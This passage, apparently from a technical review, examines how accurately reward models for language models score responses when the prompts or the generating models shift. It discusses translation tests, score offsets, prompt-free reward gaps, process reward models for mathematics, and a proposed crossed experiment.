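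Prompt changes also have an advantage because both responses in a pair share the prompt, so an error that moves their scores equally cancels out, whereas the effects of edits to two different summaries don't. This advantage is not an artefact, since it also applies to ordinary comparisons between responses to one prompt, but it depends on how strongly the score responds to the prompt.

### One small English reward model

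Translation also tests whether the reward model can read the language, which matters little when a developer switches between two English-writing generators. DeBERTaV3 may have learned little French, German or Spanish in pre-training. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) lists Wikipedia, books, news, stories and web pages as the ordinary model's training text, the same collections that earlier English models used. The multilingual version is a separate model with its own, much larger dataset. OpenAssistant's model page also lists English as the reward model's language.

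A partial inability to read French could explain both main results. A reward model that reads French poorly loses information about a French summary, which it has to judge, but can still assess whether an English summary of a French post is fluent and complete. If so, the experiment shows how much of the model's accuracy comes from reading the response alone. That is informative about summarisation but may not apply to tasks such as mathematics, where the right answer depends on the question.

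The choice of languages probably made the translation test easier. In tests by Gureja and colleagues, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 scored between 77% and 80% in French, German and Spanish but 64% in Hebrew. One based on Qwen 2 scored between 73% and 75% in the same three languages but 60.5% in Greek.

Ordinary English data can be harder for this reward model than any of the translations. OpenAssistant's model had an accuracy of 60.1% on 1,987 pairs from UltraFeedback, according to the model card of *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*. It reached 64.4% on its familiar task with both the posts and the summaries translated. A model trained on UltraFeedback reached 70.3% on the same UltraFeedback pairs, so higher accuracy is possible on that test set. But, as with other comparisons between datasets, the gap between the two can't be traced to a single cause.

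Scrambled summaries are even less like what a new language model would write. A new model may write longer answers, use more headings or make unfamiliar factual mistakes, but it won't insert an unrelated word such as "trombidiid" into a sentence about a relationship. LeVine and colleagues say that their word edits don't represent all distribution shifts, and they leave other reward models, styles and subjects to future work.

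### Newer reward models

No one appears to have repeated either experiment on a newer reward model while changing the prompt and responses separately. In the closest work on translation, Gureja and colleagues tested 25 models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. Explicit and implicit reward models lost more than 8% on average when tested in other languages instead of English. OpenAssistant's much smaller model lost a similar 7.9 points when both the prompt and responses were translated, so its overall sensitivity to translation doesn't seem peculiar to that one old model.

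General language models prompted to choose the better response lost only about 3% on average, so the loss varies a lot with the kind of judge, and perhaps with how well it handles other languages. It also varies with the task. The Llama-based reward model lost 20.8 points on general chat but only 6.6 on reasoning. Since every test item had its prompt and responses in the same language, these results can't show whether the prompt or the responses caused the loss.

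*Poolwise* (2026) describes a more natural way to shift the prompt than using random words. Its protocol keeps each response fixed and pairs it with other prompts, including paraphrases of the original, prompts for related tasks and unrelated prompts of similar length.

The closest later test of the central claim uses new generators instead of edited text. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, then tested them on seen and unseen prompts, each with responses from seen and unseen generators. On unseen prompts, switching to unseen generators lowered one model's rank correlation with a reference reward model from 0.705 to 0.587. This supports the idea that unfamiliar responses do substantial extra damage, and it avoids the problems of translation and scrambling. The study doesn't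 test the calibration pattern, which still seems to rest on one small reward model and one summarisation dataset.

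## How much a reward score depends on the prompt

A reward model can stay accurate on changed prompts that it cannot interpret. Some of its errors may cancel in pairwise comparisons, and it may score responses largely without reference to the prompt. Both could help explain why translating the prompts in LeVine and colleagues' experiment reduced accuracy much less than translating the summaries.

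### Errors that cancel within a prompt

Suppose that a reward model's error on an unfamiliar prompt $x$ adds the same amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. The gap between two responses is then

$$\begin{aligned} r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) &= \big[r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big] \\ &= r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2). \end{aligned}$$

However large the offset is, it cancels in the gap between two scores. Pairwise accuracy, confidence and ECE depend only on these gaps, so they don't change, and best-of-n picks the same response.

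Data filtering has no such protection, because it compares responses to different prompts. Suppose a developer wants the best two of four answers, and the reward model is perfect except for an offset of 4 on legal questions:

| Answer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat question, better answer | 3 | 3 |
| Chat question, worse answer | 2 | 2 |
| Legal question, better answer | 1 | 5 |
| Legal question, worse answer | 0 | 4 |

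The developer should keep the two chat answers, whose average quality is 2.5, but selecting by score keeps the two legal answers, whose average quality is 0.5. Pairwise accuracy is 100% throughout.

*Poolwise* measures how much offsets matter in real reward models. Its test set contains 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of four responses per prompt from 0 to 4. Each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected its top 30% of all responses. Their selections had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

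The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This shifts scores by a different amount for each prompt, so no pairwise test could detect it. Yet the subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered their average rating by 0.07 to 0.33. The worst-affected model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

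Offsets in those models therefore carried useful information about which prompts had received good answers. This does not hold on the newer HelpSteer2 data, where differences between prompts explain almost none of the variation in human helpfulness ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Prompt length seems to be one cause. When single-turn prompts were split by length, all 17 models compared gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, with no clear difference in human ratings. Some of the gap remained when the researchers gave every response the same generic prompt, so it comes partly from the responses. A company whose new users write longer prompts could see its average reward fall even if the answers are just as good.

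A reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can still select worse responses. In another *Poolwise* experiment, the researchers trained two versions of a small Qwen3 reward model on HelpSteer. One loss included each prompt's average rating, and the other used only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The version trained on differences had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.12 lower. The usual Bradley–Terry loss also uses only such differences.

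The evidence is weaker that this damages language models trained on the selected data. The researchers found no difference between a policy trained on data filtered with the subtraction and one trained on data filtered without it. But both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained model, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

Cancellation can explain only part of the translation result. A pure offset would have left accuracy and confidence unchanged, but accuracy fell by 2 points and confidence probably fell by more. Translating the prompts must also have changed the score gaps, though not by enough to reorder many pairs.

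### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses may depend little on the prompt, because training doesn't require it to. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most pairs in a preference dataset contain responses that appear with no other prompt. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning what preferred responses look like, without learning which prompts each kind suits. The researchers took pairs from two datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and replaced their prompts with random ones from the same dataset. The score gaps still centred on their original values.

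To measure this, Mao and colleagues split each score gap into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ for a pair of responses is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the full gap and the average runs over prompts that could have led to these two responses. Once this number is subtracted, the reward model has no overall preference between the responses until it has a specific prompt.

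For example, a pair of responses with reward gaps of 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts has a prompt-free gap of 1, which leaves a prompt-related gap of 2 under the first prompt. If the gap were 3 under all three prompts, all of it would be prompt-free. A simple numerical search finds the prompt-free gap, so the method needs no second reward model.

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses. This makes the split hard to interpret for very specific responses. If only one prompt in the data could plausibly have produced a pair, that prompt gets nearly all the weight, and the entire gap counts as prompt-free even if the reward model used the prompt properly.

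A large prompt-free gap can be appropriate, since a clear, correct answer beats a garbled one under almost any prompt. Mao and colleagues worry more about biases such as favouring long responses. Their method trains the reward model first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and returns the others to the pool for later. They report that this improves generalization.

### Removing the question from mathematics problems

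Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how well reward models can score mathematical solutions without the question. They used two process reward models from the Skywork family and two models from RLHFlow, one that scores individual steps and one that scores the whole solution. The problems came from five datasets, ranging from GSM8K's school word problems to OlympiadBench's competition problems.

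The researchers deleted the question, swapped it for a different one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In other tests they kept the question and deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They plotted how much the smaller Skywork model's scores changed, using 32 solutions per problem. Among the changes to the question, deleting it changed the scores least and randomizing its numbers generally changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Deleting everything in the solution except the final answer changed the scores much more than deleting the question.

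The plots give no average changes, but the best-of-n results show the practical effect. Each figure below is the share of problems solved, averaged over four of the datasets:

| Reward model | No selection | Original question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| RLHFlow whole-solution, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
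| RLHFlow step-by-step, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 81% of the improvement from selection. The Skywork figure is the least certain, because selection added only about 2 points even with the question included. For Skywork, deleting the question slightly raised accuracy on two of the four datasets, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which is probably noise.

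Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. The last column complicates that conclusion, because both RLHFlow models clearly used the question when they had one. With the wrong question, they did slightly worse than no selection, whereas a model that ignored the question would pick the same solution whatever question came with it.

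Deleting the question may do little harm because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers and shows what the writer was trying to find. An arithmetic slip is visible in the solution. Without the question, a solution that correctly answers a misread version of it should be much harder to catch, and the averages don't show these cases separately. The scores also moved when the numbers in the question changed, which is not a flaw because the old solution was then usually wrong.

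### Wrong prompts in everyday tasks

*Poolwise* found that scores on general requests depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers paired each HelpSteer2 response with other prompts without changing the response. The table gives the average size of the score change, up or down, for paraphrases and the average fall in score for the other prompts. Both are shown as ranges across the six reward models, in standard deviations of the original scores.

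| Prompt given with the response | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase of its own prompt | 0.12–0.23 |
| Narrower or broader version of the question | 0.67–1.29 |
| Prompt for a related but different task | 1.08–2.55 |
| Random prompt | 1.09–3.65 |

Rewording the request barely changes the score, and the score falls further as the response fits the request less well, which is roughly how a good reward model should behave. A response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four random ones in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

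The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the scores, with separate terms for the prompt, the response, and whether the two belonged together. Whether they belonged together had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response. Even when responses were paired with the wrong prompts, changing the prompt moved a score about as much as changing the response.

These results fit with those of Mao and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 2.0 and 1.0, and the same answers score −1.5 and −2.5 when the prompt is replaced with one about tax law. Each score has fallen by 3.5, but the gap is still 1. A test of score levels would show that the prompt has a large effect, while a test of score gaps would show no effect. *Poolwise* makes the same point about earlier tests that used gaps. Much of the penalty for a wrong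 prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Changing the prompt also changed the gaps between the reward scores of different responses. Among HelpSteer responses to the same prompt, a human rating one standard deviation higher went with a reward score 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, that difference fell to between −0.19 and 0.21, depending on the model. Three of the six models then tended to give slightly lower scores to the responses that people had rated higher.

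Deleting the question therefore did far more damage here than in mathematics. One likely reason is that a worked solution reveals much of its question, while it is hard to tell whether three suggestions for a birthday present are helpful without knowing who the present is for. The models also differ, since QRM-Llama3-8B was not among the six. Mao and colleagues tested it on its own training pairs, where it may simply have learned which response wins.

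Small details of the input can also change how much the score depends on the prompt. Removing the special marker at the end of each response cut Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's penalty for a random prompt from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51. A developer who formats the input slightly wrong could conclude that a reward model ignores prompts when it normally doesn't.

### When the prompt decides which answer is better

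A random prompt is an easy test, because a reward model only has to detect that the response is off topic. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,097 requests. Language models wrote four answers to each request, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four.

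In one example, two users ask for a definition of armed robbery, one to draft legal documents and the other to prepare a safety workshop for teenagers. The first needs a terse, formal answer, and the second needs a long, casual one. Both answers are on topic for both prompts, so the reward model has to score them by how well they fit what each user wants.

The design also gives an exact baseline for a reward model that ignores the prompt. Each pair of answers appears under two prompts, one favouring each answer. Such a model ranks the pair the same way both times, so it is right exactly once. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 50%, however well it judges general quality, and its top choice among the four answers is right 25% of the time.

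Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest average pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, of the 24 models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested. It did best on safety, one of the four subject areas, at 73.2%. Most other explicit reward models scored between 62% and 68%, and two implicit reward models scored about 55%. One older explicit model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0%, which is what a model would get by ignoring the prompt or by scoring at random.

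These accuracies show how often a reward model's ranking changes correctly with the prompt. For each pair, the model can be right under both prompts, wrong under both, or right under one. The share of pairs it gets right under both, minus the share it gets wrong under both, is twice its accuracy minus 1, or 40% at 70% accuracy. If the model never reversed a ranking in the wrong direction, its ranking followed the prompt on 40% of pairs and stayed the same on the other 60%. Under the same assumption, the implicit models' rankings followed the prompt on only about 10% of pairs.

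Zhou and Li also checked whether the ranking of all four answers stayed the same under two paraphrases of the prompt. The two implicit models kept the same ranking in 56% and 59% of cases, close to the 60% of the most consistent explicit model. When accuracy is near 50%, this consistency is not a sign of a good model, because a reward model can rank answers consistently if its scores depend little on what the user asked for.

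Some of the shortfall from 100% may come from debatable labels, because language models wrote every answer and every tailored prompt, and the researchers inspected only a 20% sample by hand. But debatable labels can't explain why models given the same test differ by 15 points. Using a larger model isn't a simple fix. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the four answers directly, reached 69.8% and kept the same ranking across paraphrases only 16% of the time.

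In *Poolwise*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B 99% of the time scored a response higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts. The same model reached 70% in *RMGAP*, which shows that recognising a relevant answer is much easier than recognising the one a particular user wants. Insensitivity to the prompt is therefore a failure in itself, even though it keeps a reward model from losing accuracy in other tests.

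### Interpreting a small drop in accuracy

If a test changes only the prompts and keeps the responses and labels, a reward model that ignores the prompt loses no accuracy, and neither does a perfect one. LeVine and colleagues' 2-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how well their reward model understood French posts. Their test with scrambled prompts is more informative, because a prompt of random words contains no information about the task, so any accuracy that remains has to come from the responses. Most of the accuracy remained, which suggests that this reward model scored summaries largely by how they read.

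If the drop is small, a developer can probably keep using the reward model to choose between responses to one prompt, as long as the new users want the same qualities in an answer as the old ones. That is plausible when the model moves from scoring summaries of Reddit posts to scoring summaries of news articles. It is less plausible for a chat company that signs up law firms, because lawyers may prefer a terse, exact answer to the friendly explanation that chat users liked. A test that keeps the old labels can't reveal this change in preferences, because it still counts the originally preferred response as correct.

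A small drop also doesn't show that scores are comparable across prompts, as they need to be for filtering a mixed dataset or applying a fixed cut-off. In *Poolwise*, cut-offs that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in their responses as well as their prompts, so the change can't be attributed to prompts alone.

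Errors can also cancel when a different language model writes the responses, unlike the effects of translating or scrambling each summary separately. If a reward model overrates everything the new model writes by the same amount, the error cancels when both responses in a pair come from that model, but not when one comes from the old model. The measured damage from response shift can therefore depend on how the experimenter pairs the responses.

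## Responses written by other models

LeVine and colleagues changed existing summaries only by translating or scrambling them. Tests in which a different language model answers the same prompts are closer to what a developer faces, but their results are more difficult to interpret because the better answer in a new pair may simply be harder to pick out.

### Llama 3 answers and news summaries

In September 2024, Lin and colleagues tested each shift separately, using reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. In the response test, reward models trained on UltraFeedback scored new answers from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and from another version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through further preference training. In the prompt test, reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts scored summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

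They were mainly interested in the type of reward model, and they report that explicit reward models were consistently more accurate than implicit ones in both tests. Razin and colleagues rule out one explanation, that implicit models are less accurate because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

The two tests can't show which shift is worse, because one uses general instructions with GPT-4 labels and the other uses summarisation with human labels. UltraFeedback already mixes answers from many models, so switching to Llama 3 responses may be only a mild change. The news summaries may also come from different generators than the Reddit summaries, in which case the prompt test includes some response shift.

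Lin and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on five others, so the prompts, responses and labellers all changed at once. An explicit Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 77.5% accuracy to an average of 65.6%, and an implicit one fell from 74.8% to 62.0%. Across three base models and three training sets, explicit models lost about 10 points on average and implicit models about 13.

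Some of these losses have little to do with unfamiliar data. The table compares the UltraFeedback model with explicit Gemma-2B models that learned from each test set's own training data:

| Test set | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.0% | 70.4% |

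A reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Chatbot Arena as a model trained on Arena itself, even though Arena has different prompts, different generators and human judges. The comparison slightly favors the UltraFeedback model, since Arena has only about 22,000 examples and UltraFeedback has 340,000. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the UltraFeedback model did nearly 20 points worse than on its own data. A model trained and tested on HH-RLHF also scored about 7 points lower than the UltraFeedback model did on its own data, so about 7 points of the drop probably reflect a harder or noisier test.

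### Closer pairs and larger errors

A reward model can lose accuracy on a new generator's answers without becoming any worse at judging them. Suppose that the better answer in each pair leads by $d$ in true quality, and that the reward model's error on the gap follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With $d = s = 1$, accuracy is 84%. If the new answers are half as far apart in quality, accuracy falls to 69%. It also falls to 69% if the answers are as far apart as before but the unfamiliar text doubles the error. Labels on the new generator's answers could shrink the error, but they would not move the answers further apart.

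This probably affected Lin and colleagues' response test. UltraFeedback compares answers from different models, which can differ a lot in quality, while each new test set contains answers from a single version of Llama 3.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the generator affects the difficulty of spotting mistakes. Fifteen language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the same 15 models then judged whether each solution was correct. The verifiers were ordinary language models following a prompt, with no labelled training set of solutions, so the study can't measure response shift in the strict sense. It does show how a change of generator can make mistakes easier or harder to spot even without response shift.

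To compare generators on the same problems, Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems where every generator had made at least one mistake. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Suppose half of each generator's solutions are wrong and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones. Discarding the rejected solutions would then raise the share of correct solutions from 50% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 53% for Qwen3-32B.

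The likely reason is that weak generators make more visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. Harder problems don't seem to be the cause, since they made verifiers reject more correct solutions but had no clear effect on how many wrong solutions the verifiers caught. A reward model would probably also struggle with a strong generator's less visible mistakes, even after training on thousands of labelled solutions from that generator.

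### New questions and new solution steps

In mathematics, an answer key can settle whether a final answer is right, which makes it easier to keep the labelling rule fixed. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* for an early test that changed the questions but kept the same generator. They had trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model, both based on GPT-4, on mathematics problems. The outcome reward model predicts only whether a whole solution is correct. The test questions came from American exams published after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's pretraining data.

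Each reward model chose among 100 solutions per question. The table also gives the accuracy of majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. The paper's text mentions 224 questions, but its four groups add up to 234.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
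| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process reward model beat voting on every exam, including two in subjects outside mathematics. The outcome reward model did worse than voting on all three AP exams, although it had slightly beaten voting on the familiar kind of problem. The samples are small, and the process reward model's lead over voting in calculus is three questions. Lightman and colleagues describe the shift as modest.

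*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng et al., 2025) distinguishes two problems for process reward models. Question shift occurs when a model trained on school and university problems scores olympiad problems. Step shift occurs when another generator solves the same problem through different steps, so it is response shift at the level of individual steps.

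The paper's evidence that model family and size change the solution steps is a single puzzle, which gives the pairwise sums of five numbers and asks for the largest number. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated the answer, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters set up equations, and one with 1.5 billion tried out possibilities in a short chain and got the answer wrong. The example makes step shift plausible but doesn't show how common it is or how much it reduces accuracy.

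Zhu and colleagues add similar solved questions and similar labelled steps to the reward model's input to help with both shifts. They tested this on ProcessBench, which scores a model on finding the first wrong step in a faulty solution and on accepting a correct one. The F1 score below is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so a model needs to do well on both to score high.

| Examples in the input | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
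|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Similar questions helped more on average, but this doesn't mean that question shift does more damage, because the retrieved questions come with their solutions and so supply similar steps as well. How much a fix helps is also a poor measure of how large the problem was.

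Two reward models can lose accuracy on harder questions in different ways. A Qwen2.5-Math reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' data found 48% of first errors on MATH and 30% on the much harder Omni-MATH, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell only from 90% to 86%. Skywork-PRM-7B found 44% of first errors on MATH and 14% on Omni-MATH, and the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 69% to 42%.

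Longer solutions can cause some of this loss without any shift. If a reward model approves each correct step with 98% probability, independently of the others, it accepts 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 67% of correct twenty-step solutions.

### Reward models that learned from a weaker generator

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested reward models on generators stronger than the ones that had produced their training data. To label a step, they had the training generator continue from it 16 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Their method gives extra weight to the successful continuations. The table shows its results on 500 MATH problems, with the reward model choosing among 64 solutions:

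| Generator in the test | Generator of the training data | One solution | Best of 64 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

The gain was about 11 or 12 points with the original generators and 4 to 6 points with the stronger ones. Stronger generators leave fewer errors to fix, but the share of errors removed was also lower. Even that share isn't a clean measure of the effect of unfamiliarity, because a strong generator's remaining failures are mostly on hard problems, and on some of them all 64 solutions may be wrong.

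On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the outcome reward model trained on Mistral solutions raised the Mistral generator's accuracy from 78.1% to 88.1%. When the same model chose among 64 solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, one fewer problem was answered correctly than with a single solution. The entropy-regularized process reward model raised DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's accuracy from 88.2% to 90.7%, so the outcome reward model had failed to pick correct solutions that were available. This could be because the text was unfamiliar or because the mistakes were harder to spot.

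Zhang and colleagues suggest a cause involving the labels. Suppose a valid but difficult step leads Mistral to the right answer in 2 of 16 attempts, while DeepSeek would reach it in 12. The reward model learns that the step is bad because Mistral usually failed after taking it. Switching generators then changes the correct label as well as the text, so the test doesn't measure response shift alone.

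Outcome reward models also did badly in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise correct translations of ordinary sentences into formal logic. On familiar data, an outcome and a process reward model both had an AUROC of about 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. On six datasets in other formal styles, the outcome reward model scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The process reward model scored between 0.56 and 0.80, and did slightly better on three of the six than on familiar data. The datasets differ in sentences and errors as well as style, so the cause of the lower scores is unclear.

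Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared several process reward models on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and concluded that such models generalise poorly across generators. The simpler explanation that some of the reward models were better than others fits their results at least as well. Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow models, which were trained on Mistral or DeepSeek solutions, did poorly with both generators. The Qwen2.5-Math reward models did well with both, although they were trained only on Qwen solutions. If familiarity with the generator had mattered most, they should have done well with Qwen and badly with Llama.

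The phrase "cross-family" can be misleading in this literature. *HSRM* (2026) presents a verifier that reads a generator's internal states, and its section on cross-family generalisation reports good results with three Llama models as well as the original Qwen models. However, the researchers trained a new verifier on each Llama model's solutions. The results show that the training method works for another family, but not that a trained verifier can judge solutions from a family it wasn't trained on.

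### Favouring solutions from the same family

Familiar text can also make a verifier too lenient. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models from several families solve problems from nine benchmarks and check their own and one another's solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or models in their family, and slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other families. In a smaller comparison with 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers also approved more wrong solutions when the other model's solutions resembled their own.

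The verifiers were most reliable on the least familiar solutions, which is the opposite of what response shift would predict. On more familiar solutions, they may have preferred their own style or made the same mistakes as the generator. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A verifier that makes the same algebra mistake as the generator will approve the result however the generator words it.

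It's also hard to separate the effect of model family from that of strength. A strong model's relatives tend to be strong too, and their mistakes are harder for any judge to detect. Conversely, the 17% detection rate above may partly reflect shared family, since Qwen2.5-72B was judging another Qwen model.

Models catch some of their own mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three generators check the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. If they had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so they must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

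Lu and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, used prompted language models as verifiers. A trained reward model can be linked to a generator through the language model it started from or through the solutions in its labelled data. For example, a reward model built on Qwen could have been trained on labelled Llama solutions. No one appears to have tested whether such a model would be biased towards either family.

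### Long reasoning traces

Newer reasoning models write very different responses, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A process reward model trained on older models' solutions will therefore have been trained on very few examples of self-correction.

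Zhang and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, which makes sense if one mistake ruins everything after it. If a reasoning model makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer another way, the abandoned step would still lower the whole solution's score. This could cause errors even when the reward model judges each step correctly.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark that tests process reward models on long chains of thought. It contains solutions by models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 to problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. DeltaBench can show how well existing reward models detect errors in these solutions, but isolating the effect of the long reasoning style would also require short solutions to the same problems with equally subtle errors. *Process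 Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) still describes process rewards as inaccurate on complex and out-of-distribution tasks.

### Crossing prompts with generators

A better experiment would use one reward model and test it on every combination of old and new prompts with old and new generators. Both generators would answer every prompt, and the same judges would label all the pairs without knowing which model wrote them. These invented results show how to read such a test:

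| | Training generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts like those in training | 80% | 74% |
| New prompts | 77% | 68% |

Here accuracy falls from 80% to 77% with the new prompts, to 74% with the new generator, and to 68% with both. The combined loss of 12 points is 3 more than the sum of the separate losses. In LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment, the combined loss was roughly equal to the sum. Comparing the 77% with the 74% is enough to show which shift is worse, because both start from 80%. With about 1,700 independent pairs in each cell, a difference of 3 points would be about two standard errors.

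The pairs in each cell would also need to be equally hard. One way to do this is to have ten people judge every pair, then select pairs so that each cell has the same mix of near-unanimous and divided votes. Both answers in a pair should come from the same generator, so that a general tendency to overrate one generator cancels out. A separate set of pairs with one answer from each generator could measure that tendency.

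Human agreement is an imperfect guide to what a reward model finds hard, so it would help to train a second reward model on the new generator's answers to the original training prompts. Suppose the results on those prompts were as follows:

| | Pairs from the old generator | Pairs from the new generator |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the old generator | 80% | 70% |
| Reward model trained on the new generator | 76% | 74% |

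The first reward model is 10 points less accurate on the new generator's pairs than on the old generator's. The second model, which was trained on the new generator's pairs, reaches only 74% on them, so about 6 of the 10 points reflect harder pairs and 4 reflect unfamiliarity. This assumes that the two training sets are equally large and equally informative. The second model scores 4 points below the first on the old generator's pairs, which is a useful check because unfamiliarity should lower each model's accuracy on the other generator's pairs.

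Hong and colleagues' test of Llama and Qwen reward models comes closest to this design because it combined seen and unseen prompts with seen and unseen generators. Its main measure, rank correlation with a reference reward model, also tends to fall when the responses are closer in quality, which could explain some of the drop from 0.705 to 0.587 with unseen generators.

Testing a reward model on responses from only one new generator wouldn't separate the effects of strength and style, because the generator could be unusual in both. Comparing equally strong models from different families would show the effect of family, and comparing small and large models from one family would show the effect of strength. Whether new prompts do more damage than a new generator would still depend on how far the new prompts are from the old ones. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles might do less damage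 than a new generator, but moving to legal contracts might do more.

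## Wording and the tokens a reward model has seen

When a new language model answers old prompts, the quality, content and wording of the answers can all change at once. Paraphrasing changes mostly the wording. Lin and colleagues had observed that implicit reward models tend to rank responses less accurately than explicit ones, and Razin and colleagues used paraphrasing to study why. In one experiment, they reworded responses while keeping the opinions the same. The implicit models reversed almost all of their rankings, while the explicit models made no mistakes.

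### How each score depends on words

A language model turns any text into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which it uses to predict the next token. Let $h_{x,y}$ be the representation of a prompt $x$ followed by a response $y$. An explicit reward model compares it with a single learned list of weights $u$:

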